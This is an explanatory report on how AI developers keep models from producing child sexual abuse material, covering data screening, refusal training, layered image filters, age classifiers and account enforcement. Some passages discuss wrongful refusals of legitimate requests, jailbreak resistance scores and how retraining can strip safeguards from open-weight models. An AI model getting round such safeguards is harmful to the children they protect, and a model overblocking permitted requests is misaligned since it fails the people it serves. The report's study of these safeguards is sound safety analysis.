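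Amazon's experience shows how much harder it is to screen training data at full scale. According to its transparency report, the company scanned billions of items from the public web in 2025 before training its models. It flagged 1,098,047 as possible CSAM, removed them all and reported them to NCMEC. These are the 1.1 million reports that distorted NCMEC's figures for the year. In an April 2026 letter to US Senator Chuck Grassley, Amazon (2026) disclosed that its staff had since reviewed the flagged items and confirmed only 4,376. The other 99.6% were false alarms, and Amazon withdrew those reports.

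A precision of 0.4% is surprisingly low for hash matching. The likely explanation is that two perceptual hashes don't have to be identical to match, only similar enough. With a threshold as loose as Amazon's, many harmless pictures count as matches. If "billions" means at least two billion, the company still wrongly flagged fewer than one item in 1,800. But confirmed CSAM made up at most about two items in a million, so even this low error rate produced 250 false alarms for each real find.

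The loose threshold was sensible for deleting files, because losing a million harmless pictures out of billions barely affects a model, whereas a missed abuse image stays in the training data. Reports need a stricter check, but Amazon's staff reviewed the matches only after the reports had gone out. A developer can instead delete everything the software flags and report only what a person has confirmed.

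NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it couldn't act on the reports, which included neither the file nor its hash. In January 2026 an Amazon spokesperson said the company didn't have the data needed for an actionable report because of how it had obtained the files. Three months later, Amazon had found web addresses for at least some of the confirmed files and passed them to NCMEC. If Amazon had done this when it first flagged the files, NCMEC could have started trying to get the material taken down months earlier.

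Other large developers scan their training data too. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg they had found and reported possible CSAM this way. Meta and Anthropic said they search for it, and Anthropic had found nothing to report. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, said companies other than Amazon had made only "a handful" of such reports in 2025. NCMEC later counted more than 12,000 reports of CSAM in training data, which is hard to reconcile with McNulty's statement even if the count includes all 4,376 of Amazon's confirmed cases.

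None of these figures shows how much CSAM the scans missed. Amazon describes scanning for known CSAM, which does not detect new material. Thiel told Bloomberg that there are "always some errors" in this kind of sifting, and that companies racing to release models put gathering data ahead of checking it. He wants them to disclose more about where their data comes from.

### Why clean data isn't enough

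Even a perfectly cleaned dataset wouldn't guarantee a safe model, because generative models can combine things they learned separately. In 2021 OpenAI introduced its first image generator, DALL·E, with pictures of armchairs shaped like avocados. The training data presumably included few such chairs, but it included many armchairs and avocados. Similarly, a model that has learned about children from family photographs and about sex from adult pornography may be able to combine the two, even if its training data contained no abusive images.

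A developer can't remove an image generator's ability to combine ideas without ruining the model, since that ability is most of what makes it useful. But the developer can keep some ideas out of the training data. Thorn recommends separating material about children from adult sexual material in image, video and audio training data. Developers can do this by leaving out the sexual content, leaving out the children, or training separate models for different purposes.

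Runway, which makes AI video tools, uses hash matching, child-safety classifiers and language models to keep sexual content involving either minors or adults out of its training data, according to *Our Approach to Child Safety* (McDowell, 2026). For most commercial image and video generators, leaving out sexual content is probably better than leaving out children. Customers have many ordinary reasons to want children in a picture, such as making school brochures or birthday cards, while a company that already forbids pornography loses little by not training on it.

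Filtering out adult material has drawbacks, however. When OpenAI removed sexual images from the training data for DALL·E 2 in 2022, the model generated fewer pictures of women, because the filter had removed a disproportionate number of them. OpenAI corrected for this by giving more weight to some of the remaining images. A filter strict enough to keep a model from learning to depict nudity may also remove medical illustrations and classical paintings. McDowell gives no error rates for Runway's filters, so outsiders can't tell how complete the separation is.

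OpenAI's August card does not specify how much adult sexual material the company's filters remove. The card's only specific example of explicit content is sexual content involving a minor, so a company could meet that description and still train on a great deal of adult pornography.

Separation is much less practical for language models. A chatbot that knew nothing about sex or nothing about children couldn't answer a teenager's question about puberty or explain to a parent what grooming looks like. News reports, court judgments and novels discuss child abuse at length, and a model needs some of that knowledge to recognise a dangerous request. Most of the protection for text therefore has to come from training the model how to respond.

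### Training the model to refuse

After a model has learned from its main dataset, the developer trains it further on how to behave. This training might start with examples of requests paired with good answers. Then the model writes its own answers, a grader (often another AI model) scores them against the developer's rules, and the training makes the kinds of answer that score well more likely. OpenAI also trains its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, to consider the relevant rules as they reason.

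Early safety training mostly taught models to either answer a request or refuse it, a choice that depends heavily on how the request looks. A model that has learned to refuse anything that sounds alarming will turn away survivors who need help, and it may also answer a harmful request that sounds innocent.

OpenAI changed its approach with GPT-5 in August 2025, adopting "safe completion" training, which rewards the model for being as helpful as possible within the rules. The grader judges the answer itself, not just whether the model should have refused. OpenAI reported that models trained this way were substantially more helpful overall and that their remaining failures were less severe. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) also lists safe completion as a training method.

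A safe completion about weapons or drugs might explain the general science and leave out the practical details, but no partial answer is safe when the request is for sexual content about a minor. In the Model Spec's pupil and teacher example, the only safe completion is to offer to write about the consequences instead. OpenAI trains the thinking mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0 to do something similar with pictures.

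Safe completion probably helps most with borderline requests, such as a novelist's request for help writing about the aftermath of abuse. But unlike a plain refusal, a harmless answer to an abusive request may hide the attempt from anyone who checks only the output, so the system still has to record it. OpenAI's blueprint doesn't mention safe completion, though its recommendation on detecting attempts would cover this.

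### What OpenAI's scores measure

OpenAI's system cards include a test category called "sexual/minors". The August 2026 card has the following scores for ChatGPT's models.

| Model | Score | Failures per 100 test conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.872 | 12.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.829 | 17.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 0.991 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 0.939 | 6.1 |
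| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 0.922 | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 0.966 | 3.4 |

The score is the share of test conversations in which the model produced nothing that OpenAI's policies forbid. OpenAI bases the conversations on examples from real use that its existing models weren't yet handling well. It switches off the filters and other system-level safeguards for the test and runs the models at their lowest reasoning setting because that is how most people use them.

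The test requests are unusually hard, and in the real product a filter might catch what the model lets through, so a score of 0.922 doesn't mean that ChatGPT gives abuse material to 8% of the people who ask for it. The score also doesn't distinguish a mildly inappropriate sentence from an explicit story. OpenAI used another measure for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which estimated how often the model would break a rule across all its ordinary outputs. For harassment, the estimate was about one output in 2,100. Failure rates are far lower in ordinary use because most people never ask for anything forbidden, so they are a poor guide to how a model responds to someone who does.

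The score fell from 0.991 in May to 0.922 in August, but OpenAI compares the August models only with the June version and finds no statistically significant difference in this category. The test seems to be small, which would explain that result. OpenAI doesn't give the number of conversations in the card, but the scores fit a set of about 115, with one failure in May, seven in June and nine for Sol in August. With nine failures in 115, the true failure rate on such conversations could be anywhere from about 4% to 14%. The increase from seven failures to nine could easily be chance, but the increase from one to nine is harder to explain that way, and OpenAI doesn't discuss it.

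OpenAI has since released GPT-6 and GPT-6.2. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the largest GPT-6 model, did as well as or better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all its safety evaluations. The smaller GPT-6 Luna did slightly worse than its predecessor on the sexual/minors evaluation, but the difference was not statistically significant.

It is difficult to judge whether the models have improved over a longer period. In December 2025, OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.2 Thinking scores of 0.935 and 0.970 in the same category. These look similar to the August scores, but OpenAI warns against comparing results from different system cards because its policies, graders and test conversations change. Such changes are reasonable for a company trying to keep its tests difficult, but they leave the public without a consistent measure for the one kind of content that OpenAI says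 its models must never produce.

The scores may also be a poor measure of how well models resist people who set out to defeat the training. In the GPT-6 card, OpenAI reports how often models withstood a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past safety training. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 48.3% of those about severe violence, although it had scored 0.959 on violent wrongdoing in the August benchmark. OpenAI says a low result was expected because it had built the jailbreaks to beat its earlier models. Astra refused 98.3% after new training, and half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI hadn't used in that training. This is good evidence that training can make models much better at resisting jailbreaks, but the set covers biology, violence and hacking and has no category for sexual content involving minors.

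A developer could also get a perfect score by making the model refuse everything. OpenAI therefore separately measures how often its models refuse legitimate requests, and it suspects that some of GPT-6 Luna's better jailbreak results reflect a general tendency to refuse. For child safety, OpenAI publishes the failure rate on abusive requests, but it gives no separate refusal rate for survivors, parents and teachers, which would be useful alongside it.

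### When anyone can download the model

A fairly small amount of further training can remove an open-weight model's refusals without much harm to its other abilities. Cleaning the training data is a more durable safeguard because the user has to train the model on what the developer left out, though a determined user can still do this.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this difference in *Deep Ignorance*. They filtered text about dangerous biology out of language models' training data, then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge with further training. The filtered models resisted training on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after the main training could resist. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

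The result favours cleaning the data, but it may not carry over fully to abuse imagery. Someone who wants to restore a model's knowledge of biological weapons has to find specialised text that few people possess, but offenders often already have collections of abuse images. Image models may also need less new material than language models, particularly if they can already combine related ideas.

The IWF's first study of AI-generated CSAM, in October 2023, found that offenders could legally download everything they needed and then make as many images as they wanted offline, where nobody could detect them. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which covers sexual deepfakes of adults as well as children, concluded that a small number of image models had enabled most of the harm. The developers of these models had trained them on web data containing pornography, released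 the weights and added too few safeguards. The researchers saw the same pattern emerging with video models in 2025.

This evidence only shows which models people misuse, so it can't prove that better filtering would have prevented the abuse. If those developers had been more careful, offenders might have turned to other models. Releasing a new model carefully also does nothing about the older models that people have already downloaded. But new releases still matter because offenders want better output. The IWF found a surge in AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, when video generators were improving quickly. A developer that releases a much more capable video model without safeguards could make the problem worse, no matter how many old image models are in circulation.

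Some safeguards that a developer builds in before publishing a model's weights will still work afterwards. The most valuable is probably keeping sexual content out of the training data of any model that can make realistic pictures of people. A developer can also limit the types of output a model can produce. For example, OpenAI's text-only gpt-oss models can't make images however someone retrains them, although they could still write abusive stories.

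The developer should also test how easily the safeguards can be removed. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained a copy to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make the model. The law prevents a company from doing the same with CSAM, but it could check how much retraining a model needs before it will generate adult nudity, which would give a rough idea of how well the filtering withstands retraining. If very little retraining is enough, the developer can keep the weights private and offer the model through its own servers, where filters and account bans still work.

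Developers who publish a model can still choose which sites host it. Thorn advises them to document their training data, check the safety standards of the sites that will host the model, and avoid sites known for harmful content. It asks the hosts to vet models before accepting them and to remove any built to generate CSAM. Removing a model doesn't delete copies that people have already downloaded, but it makes the model harder for new offenders to find.

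## How do filters around a model block requests and finished images?

Training makes a model less likely to produce forbidden images, and the filters around it are meant to catch the ones it would still produce. OpenAI's April 2026 system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes three checks and reports how often they failed on prompts written to produce forbidden images.

### Three checks on one request

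If a man uploads a holiday photograph of his neighbour's daughter and asks for a sexualised version, a classifier assesses whether his request breaks OpenAI's rules before the image model receives anything. If it does, ChatGPT refuses. Stopping him at this stage uses the least computing power, because the model hasn't started generating a picture. His own words are also good evidence of what he wants.

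If the request gets through, a "safety reasoning model" examines everything about to enter the image generator, including the photograph. A violation in either the text or the photograph stops the process. The same model then checks the finished image before the man can see it. This check doesn't depend on how he worded his request, so it can catch a forbidden image even if the request looked innocent.

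An ordinary classifier learns a category from many labelled examples, so a developer who changes the rule usually has to retrain it. A reasoning model can instead read a written policy and work out whether an item breaks it. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-safeguard models do this for text, using an approach the company first built for itself. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* explains that developers can change the policy quickly and see the reasoning behind each decision. The image monitor probably works similarly, since OpenAI trained it to reason about the company's content policies.

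OpenAI has also used checks made specifically for CSAM. Its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the checks for the image generator OpenAI added to ChatGPT in March 2025. OpenAI screened uploads with hash matching and Thorn's classifier, as it does elsewhere, and ran the same classifier on generated images. Another classifier blocked generated sexual content involving minors.

The holiday photograph should pass both of the CSAM checks on uploads, because it is an ordinary picture of a child on a beach. The abuse lies in the combination of the picture and the request. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes an additional check that analyses the two together to find malicious edits. OpenAI's first video generator already had filters that analysed the upload, prompt and output together, according to the company's *Sora System Card* (2024). Before Sora's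 launch, testers had found that people could turn harmless uploads into forbidden videos, and OpenAI concluded that it needed stronger filtering.

Video filters have more to check than image filters, but they also have more time. Sora took several seconds to make a clip, so OpenAI could run slower, more precise checks without keeping users waiting. Its output classifiers examined two frames per second and blocked the video if they found it unsafe. Sora 2, released in September 2025, added sound, so its filters also checked audio transcripts, according to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025).

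Some business customers may not have all these protections. In both Sora cards, OpenAI says it scans inputs and outputs for CSAM, including those from developers and companies, unless a customer meets "rigorous" or "strict" criteria for removing the scanning. Neither card gives the criteria.

### What the filters caught

To test Images 2.0, OpenAI had the model generate images from 3,112 hostile prompts. Another AI model judged each image ten times, and OpenAI counted an image as violating if the consensus of those judgements was that it was. For each violating image, OpenAI then checked whether the prompt layer would have blocked the request and whether the image layer would have blocked the image.

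OpenAI ran the test in the standard mode and in the slower thinking mode, where the system reasons and can use tools before it produces an image. Thinking mode produced so few violating images that OpenAI ran the same prompts again to collect more.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Image layer caught | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
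| Prompt layer caught | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| At least one layer caught | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Both layers missed | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Missed images as a share of all images | 0.9% | 0.8% |

In thinking mode, the two layers failed almost independently. The image layer missed 23.1% of the violating images and the prompt layer missed 52.2%. If these failures were independent, both layers would miss about 12.0% of the images (23.1% of 52.2%), or 56 of 464. They actually both missed 58. In standard mode, the same calculation gives about 20 images, and both layers missed 27. That gap is at the edge of what chance could explain, so the layers may share a few weaknesses in that mode, but in both modes they mostly fail on different images.

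Adding a second filter doesn't always block much more. In a 2024 test of Sora on about 200 samples of nudity and suggestive content, the input checks stopped 97.25%, and adding the output checks raised this only to 97.59%, or about one more sample. A second check as good as the image layer in Images 2.0's standard mode would have raised the total to more than 99.6% if its misses were independent of those of the input checks.

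The two modes of Images 2.0 are about equally safe, in that almost the same share of hostile prompts ends in an unsafe image. In standard mode, the model produces a forbidden image for more than a fifth of these prompts, and the filters catch nearly all of them. In thinking mode, the model turns most bad requests into harmless ones (the safe completion training described earlier), and the filters catch a smaller share of what remains. This is probably because the remaining requests are subtler and harder for any filter to recognise, not because the filters are worse. Recall alone, the share that the filters catch, would wrongly make thinking mode look three times as dangerous.

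OpenAI reports that more than 99% of these prompts had a safe outcome. Much of this comes from the model rather than the filters, because 78% of the images in standard mode and 93% in thinking mode didn't break the rules in the first place. The prompts were far more adversarial than ordinary traffic, so the 0.9% figure doesn't measure how often ChatGPT's images break the rules in ordinary use.

The grader may also have made the published recall too high. Ten judgements from the same model reduce random mistakes, but they don't correct a mistake that the model makes every time. The grader and the safety monitor are both AI models applying OpenAI's policies. If both misread the same kind of picture, the grader doesn't count it among the 685, so missing it doesn't lower the filters' recall. Images that split the grader's judgements may also have been excluded. Those are probably the hardest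 to classify, so excluding them would raise the recall too.

### The missing figure for minors

All these results combine violence, sexual content and every other category that OpenAI tracks. OpenAI says in the Images 2.0 card that it runs several separate sets of evaluations for higher-risk categories involving minors, but the card does not include their results.

The Images 2.5 card is more detailed, with results for each policy category and Images 2.0 as a baseline. On this newer test, Images 2.0 showed the user an unsafe image for 1.64% of prompts, almost twice the rate in the Images 2.0 card. The different set of prompts could easily account for the difference, so the filters may not have changed. The two versions of Images 2.5, Sunburst and Flare, had rates of 1.09% and 1.41%, but neither improvement over Images 2.0 is statistically significant.

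For sexual content, unsafe images got through on 2.07% of prompts with Images 2.0, 1.04% with Flare and 0.52% with Sunburst. These percentages are consistent with four, two and one failures on a set of 193 prompts, so the fourfold drop from Images 2.0 to Sunburst may reflect a difference of only three prompts.

In the same results, protection against sexual images depends heavily on the filters. Images 2.0 produced an acceptable picture for 75.2% of prompts across all categories, but for only 10.4% of sexual prompts, 87.6% of which the filters blocked. Some of the blocked prompts might have led to harmless pictures, but the model's own behaviour clearly provides much less protection against sexual images than against hateful ones, for example.

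OpenAI has no row for minors in these results and doesn't specify whether the sexual category includes them. Sora 2's filters stopped 96.04% of adult nudity and sexual content that didn't use a real person's likeness, and 98.40% of such content that did, but the Sora 2 card has no figure for minors and only refers readers to the first Sora card for child safety. These figures are missing partly because a company can't legally generate CSAM to test its filters.

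### Judging apparent age

OpenAI has published two tests of whether a classifier can tell that a picture shows a child, which is an easier problem. A filter needs this ability because many pictures that would be acceptable of an adult are unacceptable of a child.

Age is hard to judge from a picture, even for people. Nothing visible changes on the day someone turns eighteen, and lighting, make-up and clothing can shift an estimate by years. A generated person has no true age, so the filter can only judge how old the person looks.

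A rule against all sexual imagery makes blocking less dependent on judging age correctly. In March 2025, OpenAI aimed to block erotic images of anyone, so a filter that mistook a teenager for an adult could still block an explicit image. In a product that allows erotica, the same mistake could let the image through.

For the first Sora, OpenAI built a classifier to predict whether a picture showed someone under 18. The company wanted to reject uploads showing realistic children but allow non-sexual cartoons and drawings of children. It tested the classifier on 4,974 images.

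| What the image showed | Images | Classified as a child |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic child | 1,589 | 1,555 (97.9%) |
| Realistic adult | 1,370 | 36 (2.6%) |
| Fictitious child | 1,050 | 323 (30.8%) |
| Fictitious adult | 965 | 7 (0.7%) |

The percentages here are calculated from the counts, because OpenAI seems to have swapped the accuracy figures for the two groups of adults. Recall was 97.9% and precision was 81.0%. Nearly all the false alarms were drawings or other fictitious images of children, so the classifier was better at telling children from adults than at telling photographs from drawings.

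OpenAI adapted this classifier for the March 2025 image generator to sort images into three categories: no photorealistic person, a photorealistic adult, or a photorealistic child. A picture of a parent with a child goes in the child category. On a test set of nearly 4,000 images, the classifier found 97% of the photorealistic children with a precision of 80%. It correctly labelled 77.6% of the photorealistic adults. Since it almost never missed a person, it must have labelled roughly one adult in five as a child.

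OpenAI chose to risk mistaking adults for children by having the classifier treat borderline cases as children. Even so, it identified no larger a share of children than Sora's classifier, which had misjudged only 2.6% of realistic adults. The newer test may have included more young-looking adults, which would make the comparison unfair. If it didn't, OpenAI accepted many more false alarms without finding more children.

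Error rates may also differ between racial groups. OpenAI acknowledges research showing that age-prediction models can systematically underestimate the age of people from some racial groups. The filter would then block harmless pictures of adults in those groups more often. If a model overestimates age for another group, it will miss more of that group's children, which is worse. OpenAI's two tables combine everyone, so neither problem would be visible in them.

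Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* argues that teams without breakdowns of a classifier's performance by demographic group set the wrong thresholds and misdirect human reviewers. OpenAI (2026) includes a section on demographic performance in the model card for the CSAM classifier it released in November.

### Photographs of real children

OpenAI has generally been stricter about uploaded photographs than about invented people, because an altered photograph can harm a real child. The first Sora rejected any request to animate a picture of someone under 18. If a user only described a child in words, Sora could still make the video, but with much stricter limits on sexual, violent and self-harm content.

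The March 2025 image generator similarly let users ask for a new, realistic picture of a child within OpenAI's other policies, but not edit an uploaded photograph of one. This was the rule at launch, and OpenAI said it would evaluate whether it could safely allow such edits later. When Sora 2 launched, the company restricted uploads showing any photorealistic person. If its classifiers detected a possible minor in an upload, OpenAI applied tighter thresholds to whatever the user made from it.

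A complete ban on editing has the advantage that the filter doesn't have to infer the user's intent. The man's request would fail however he worded it, provided the classifier recognised the girl as a child. But the ban would also stop her parents from brightening the same photograph or removing a stranger from the background. The joint check in Images 2.5 makes a narrower rule possible because it can take the requested edit into account, but that rule would depend on the filter interpreting the request correctly. OpenAI doesn't specify in the Images 2.0 or 2.5 card whether the 2025 ban still applies.

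### Harmless requests that get blocked

In its main test of Images 2.0, OpenAI reports the filters' catch rates but not their rate of false alarms, and catch rates mean little without it. The model produced 2,427 acceptable images in standard mode, and OpenAI doesn't report how many of them the filters would have blocked.

OpenAI did publish such figures for the March 2025 generator. On prompts from human red teamers, the filters alone allowed unsafe output 4.5% of the time and wrongly refused 5.9% of acceptable requests. When OpenAI also let the chat model refuse requests before they reached the image generator, unsafe output fell to 2.9%, but wrongful refusals rose to 14.4%.

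These prompts came from people testing the limits of the rules. On prompts that reflected real-world use, the chat model's refusals raised the rate of wrongful refusals only from 0.4% to 0.7%, and the safety score only from 92.9% to 93.2%. None of these tests measures images of children separately, and OpenAI deliberately makes its filters more cautious for those images.

The people most likely to be affected by that caution often have good reasons for their requests. A grandparent might want to restore a damaged photograph of a baby in the bath. A nurse might need an illustration of a childhood rash. A teacher might want pictures for a lesson on which kinds of touching are wrong, and blocking that request would get in the way of protecting children.

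Errors in judging age add to these cases. Suppose people upload 1,000 photographs, 100 of children and 900 of adults, and the classifier performs as it did in the March 2025 test. It would flag 97 of the children and about 180 of the adults, so nearly two thirds of the flagged photographs would show adults. Most people who uploaded those photographs of adults will never notice if a flag leads only to stricter limits on sexual content, but all of them will notice if it leads to a ban on editing.

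Users also can't easily correct a mistake if they don't know what caused it. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer using the Images 2.0 model asked for six pictures and received only a message that the safety system had rejected the request. The developer had chosen the less strict moderation setting and reported that ChatGPT always accepted the same request. This is one person's account, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

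Small error rates still affect many people because the service is so large. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with its tools. If the filters wrongly blocked one harmless request in 1,000, they would block about 4 million harmless requests a week. If one request in a million sought a sexualised picture of a child, there would be 4,000 such requests a week, and about 35 would succeed at the 0.9% failure rate from the Images 2.0 test. Both starting rates are invented, and the checks made specifically for CSAM should stop some of those 35. But the calculation shows why OpenAI can't simply loosen the filters to help the grandparent or tighten them to stop the remaining offenders.

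A company can reduce the conflict by letting filters block pictures on weak evidence, since a mistake there is usually just an annoyance. It can save human review for bans and reports to NCMEC, because a mistaken one can do real harm to an innocent parent.

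## What happens when a user keeps trying?

A filter checks one request or picture at a time, but a user may keep trying after a refusal. The man who asked for a sexualised picture of his neighbour's daughter, for example, might reword the request, come back the next evening, or open a second account. A service that keeps track of these attempts can be much surer of what he wants than one that judges each attempt separately.

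### How a service recognises a pattern

The simplest method is to count refusals. The service records how many of each account's requests it has refused and how serious they were, then acts when the total passes a limit.

Counting a user's flagged requests works well when the filter's mistakes are random. Suppose that 100 of a million users are looking for abuse material and that everyone makes three requests. The filter flags 80% of the requests from those 100 people and 1% of everyone else's. If the service acted on the first request alone, it would act against 80 offenders and about 10,000 innocent people. If it acted only when the filter flagged all three requests, it would act against about 51 offenders and one innocent person.

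A filter that misreads an innocent question once will probably misread it again, though, and a children's nurse may ask the same kind of question every working day. Two posts on OpenAI's developer forum describe bans that repeated mistakes like this could have caused. In *Manual Review Request*, a ChatGPT subscriber in South Korea wrote that OpenAI had closed their account over child safety in July 2026, although they had mostly been studying medical material for a licensing exam. In *Banned for "Child Sexual Exploitation" (False Positive)*, a developer suspected that the software had reacted to instructions telling a moderation bot to delete sexual content involving children. Outsiders can't check either story, and people who did break the rules have a motive to post similar ones.

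A better detector looks at how the requests relate to each other. In September 2025 OpenAI mentioned that it uses "context-aware classifiers" in addition to checks on single prompts, but didn't explain how they work. Classifiers of this kind generally read the earlier conversation along with the newest message. "Try that again" is ambiguous by itself, but after a refused request for a sexualised picture of a child it is a second attempt. Context can also clear a user who accepts a refusal, such as a novelist who drops the sexual content and asks about the aftermath of abuse instead of requesting the same scene in different words.

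A pattern of concerning chats can affect how the model answers as well as what happens to the account. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be more cautious with information that could be misused when someone's recent chats showed warning signs of violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). This isn't evidence that ChatGPT does the same for child abuse, but the method would be easy to apply there.

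All of this depends on knowing that two requests came from the same person. In ChatGPT, the account usually shows this, but OpenAI often can't see who is using another company's app. Its guide for developers recommends sending a "safety identifier" with each request. The developer makes the identifier by hashing the user's email address or username, which gives the same result every time but doesn't show the original. If OpenAI sees twenty refused requests with one identifier, it can tell the developer which account to close. According to the guide, identifiers also make it less likely that one person's misuse will disrupt access for the developer's whole organisation.

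However, a person who signs up with a second email address will get a second identifier. OpenAI's investigators look for banned users who return under new accounts, and the company suggests that developers compare device IDs as well as names and addresses. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI has also joined Lantern, a programme through which technology companies exchange signals about child exploitation. A ban on one service could then alert others.

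Software examines everybody's conversations to find a few offenders, which reduces users' privacy. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, their marriages and sometimes their own abuse. Identifiers add to the privacy problem because a simple hash doesn't hide an email address from someone who already has it. Anyone with a list of addresses can hash each one and look for a match.

OpenAI says that its experts review only flagged conversations and that nobody outside the responsible teams can see this information. This limit is meaningful, but it applies only to abuse review. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026) describes Project Lily, in which contractors reviewed real ChatGPT conversations, apparently to improve the models. OpenAI removed usernames, but summaries of what ChatGPT had stored about a person could still give the contractors additional context.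 A user who has heard only about the child-safety limit could easily believe that nobody can read their unflagged chats.

A service could intrude less by keeping only a count of refusals and the reason for each, and deleting the conversations sooner. It would then have less to show a reviewer, and less evidence for the police if the user turned out to be dangerous.

### Which conduct gets which response

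After a refusal, a service can require extra steps, limit how often the user can make requests, send a warning, suspend the account or close it for good. It can also report the user to NCMEC, with or without a ban. In its 2024 report under the EU's Digital Services Act, OpenAI said its choice depends on the rule broken, the severity of the violation and the user's record. It gave uploading CSAM as an example of a violation serious enough to close an account.

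In September 2025, OpenAI described almost no gradation in its response to CSAM. It said its child-safety team reported every instance, including uploads and requests, to NCMEC and immediately banned the accounts.

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced "interventions that interrupt harmful behavior and point people toward help". According to Newsroom America, someone who tries to find abusive material through ChatGPT sees a warning that describes the consequences and directs them to support. OpenAI removes the flagged conversation and pauses the user's access to ChatGPT for 24 hours, but keeps the specialist support available. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions and eventually to account closure or a report to the authorities.

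OpenAI's published descriptions fit together roughly as follows.

| What the user does | What OpenAI describes doing | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads CSAM | Reports to NCMEC and bans at once | September 2025 account |
| Asks a model to generate CSAM | Reports to NCMEC and bans at once | September 2025 account |
| Tries to get sexual stories about minors | Bans; reports if apparent CSAM is involved | September 2025 account |
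| Tries to find abusive material | Warns, removes the conversation, pauses access for 24 hours | November 2026 announcement |
| Commits repeated violations after a warning | Restricts for longer, then may close the account or report | November 2026 announcement |
| Tries to bypass safeguards | May warn or close the account | Help page on account warnings |

The man in the example asked for a sexualised picture of a real child, so according to the 2025 account, OpenAI would ban and report him on his first attempt. Someone who asks ChatGPT where to find illegal images would get the warning. The line between a warning and a ban is less clear than it appears in the table. OpenAI's help page on account warnings lists sexual content involving minors as a possible reason for a warning, and child exploitation or abuse as a possible reason for closing an account. A request for a suggestive story about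 a teenager could reasonably fall under either.

It's also unclear whether the warnings make OpenAI more lenient. If the "requests" it reported in 2025 included requests for help finding CSAM, a first attempt of that kind now has a milder consequence. If they included only requests to generate CSAM, OpenAI has added a penalty where it may previously have just refused.

The argument for warning people first is that some of them haven't yet seen any abuse material and might still stop. A ban closes the account but doesn't address the interest that led to the request. The argument against is that a warned offender knows the company has noticed him, and may delete files or become more careful before anyone contacts the police. That risk is a good reason to reserve warnings for people who are only searching, and to report immediately when there is an identifiable child or an actual file. It is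 also a reason for OpenAI to keep a copy of a conversation it removes from the user's account, at least when it may later have to report the user.

Graded responses also reduce the damage when the software flags an innocent user. A student who loses access for a day is harmed much less than one whom OpenAI reports as a suspected offender. Police might question an innocent person or seize their devices, and even an accusation that never leads to charges can be devastating.

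Users can appeal against warnings, suspensions and closures, and OpenAI's help page says that discussing a sensitive topic doesn't by itself lead to a permanent closure. But the page asks users to explain why a warning or closure was a mistake, which is difficult if they don't know what they supposedly did. The developer with the moderation bot complained of losing access without warning and being unable to check whether someone else had used the account. OpenAI could give the date and general nature of the flagged activity. This would help innocent users more than offenders, who already know what they asked for, although very precise explanations could help offenders avoid the filter.

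### Whether warnings deter people

The best evidence comes from Pornhub, a large legal pornography site. In February 2021 its owner, Aylo, began showing UK users a warning when they searched for terms associated with CSAM. In March 2022 the site added a chatbot called reThink, built by the IWF. Both told users that the material was illegal and directed them to Stop It Now, an anonymous helpline and website run by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British child-protection charity.

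*reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) analysed data up to August 2023 and found a statistically significant fall in CSAM-related searches over the course of the project. Most sessions that triggered the warning once didn't appear to include another such search. NWG Network, a British charity that works against child exploitation, puts the share at 82%. Users who saw the warning more than once tended to search for other things afterwards.

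These results are encouraging, but they don't show how much effect the warning had. The researchers had no data from before February 2021 and no group of users who searched for the same terms without seeing a warning. Some of the 82% would have stopped anyway. According to the Internet Watch Foundation, Aylo's list has more than 28,000 banned terms in several languages, so some people probably triggered the warning by accident. People who switched to terms not on the list would also look the same in these data as people who had lost interest.

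Another weakness is that the study measured sessions rather than people. Aylo tracked each session with a cookie, a small file in the user's browser, so one session could cover weeks or months of visits. This makes the 82% more impressive than it would be for a single evening. But someone who deleted the cookie or switched devices would appear as a new session, and the researchers couldn't tell how often this happened.

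Very few people went on to seek help. The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times by the IWF's count, though Aylo's own figure was 2.2 million. Using the higher number:

| What people did | Number | Share of chatbot displays |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the chatbot for more information or Stop It Now's services | 1,656 | About 1 in 1,700 |
| Clicked through to the Stop It Now website | 490 | About 1 in 5,700 |
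| Called or messaged the helpline | 68 contacts from 46 people | About 1 in 41,000 |

The true number of helpline contacts may be higher, because callers to an anonymous service needn't say what prompted them. Even so, the trial provides much stronger evidence that warnings interrupt searches than that they get people into treatment. Visits to the website from the chatbot also declined over time, although overall use of the helpline rose.

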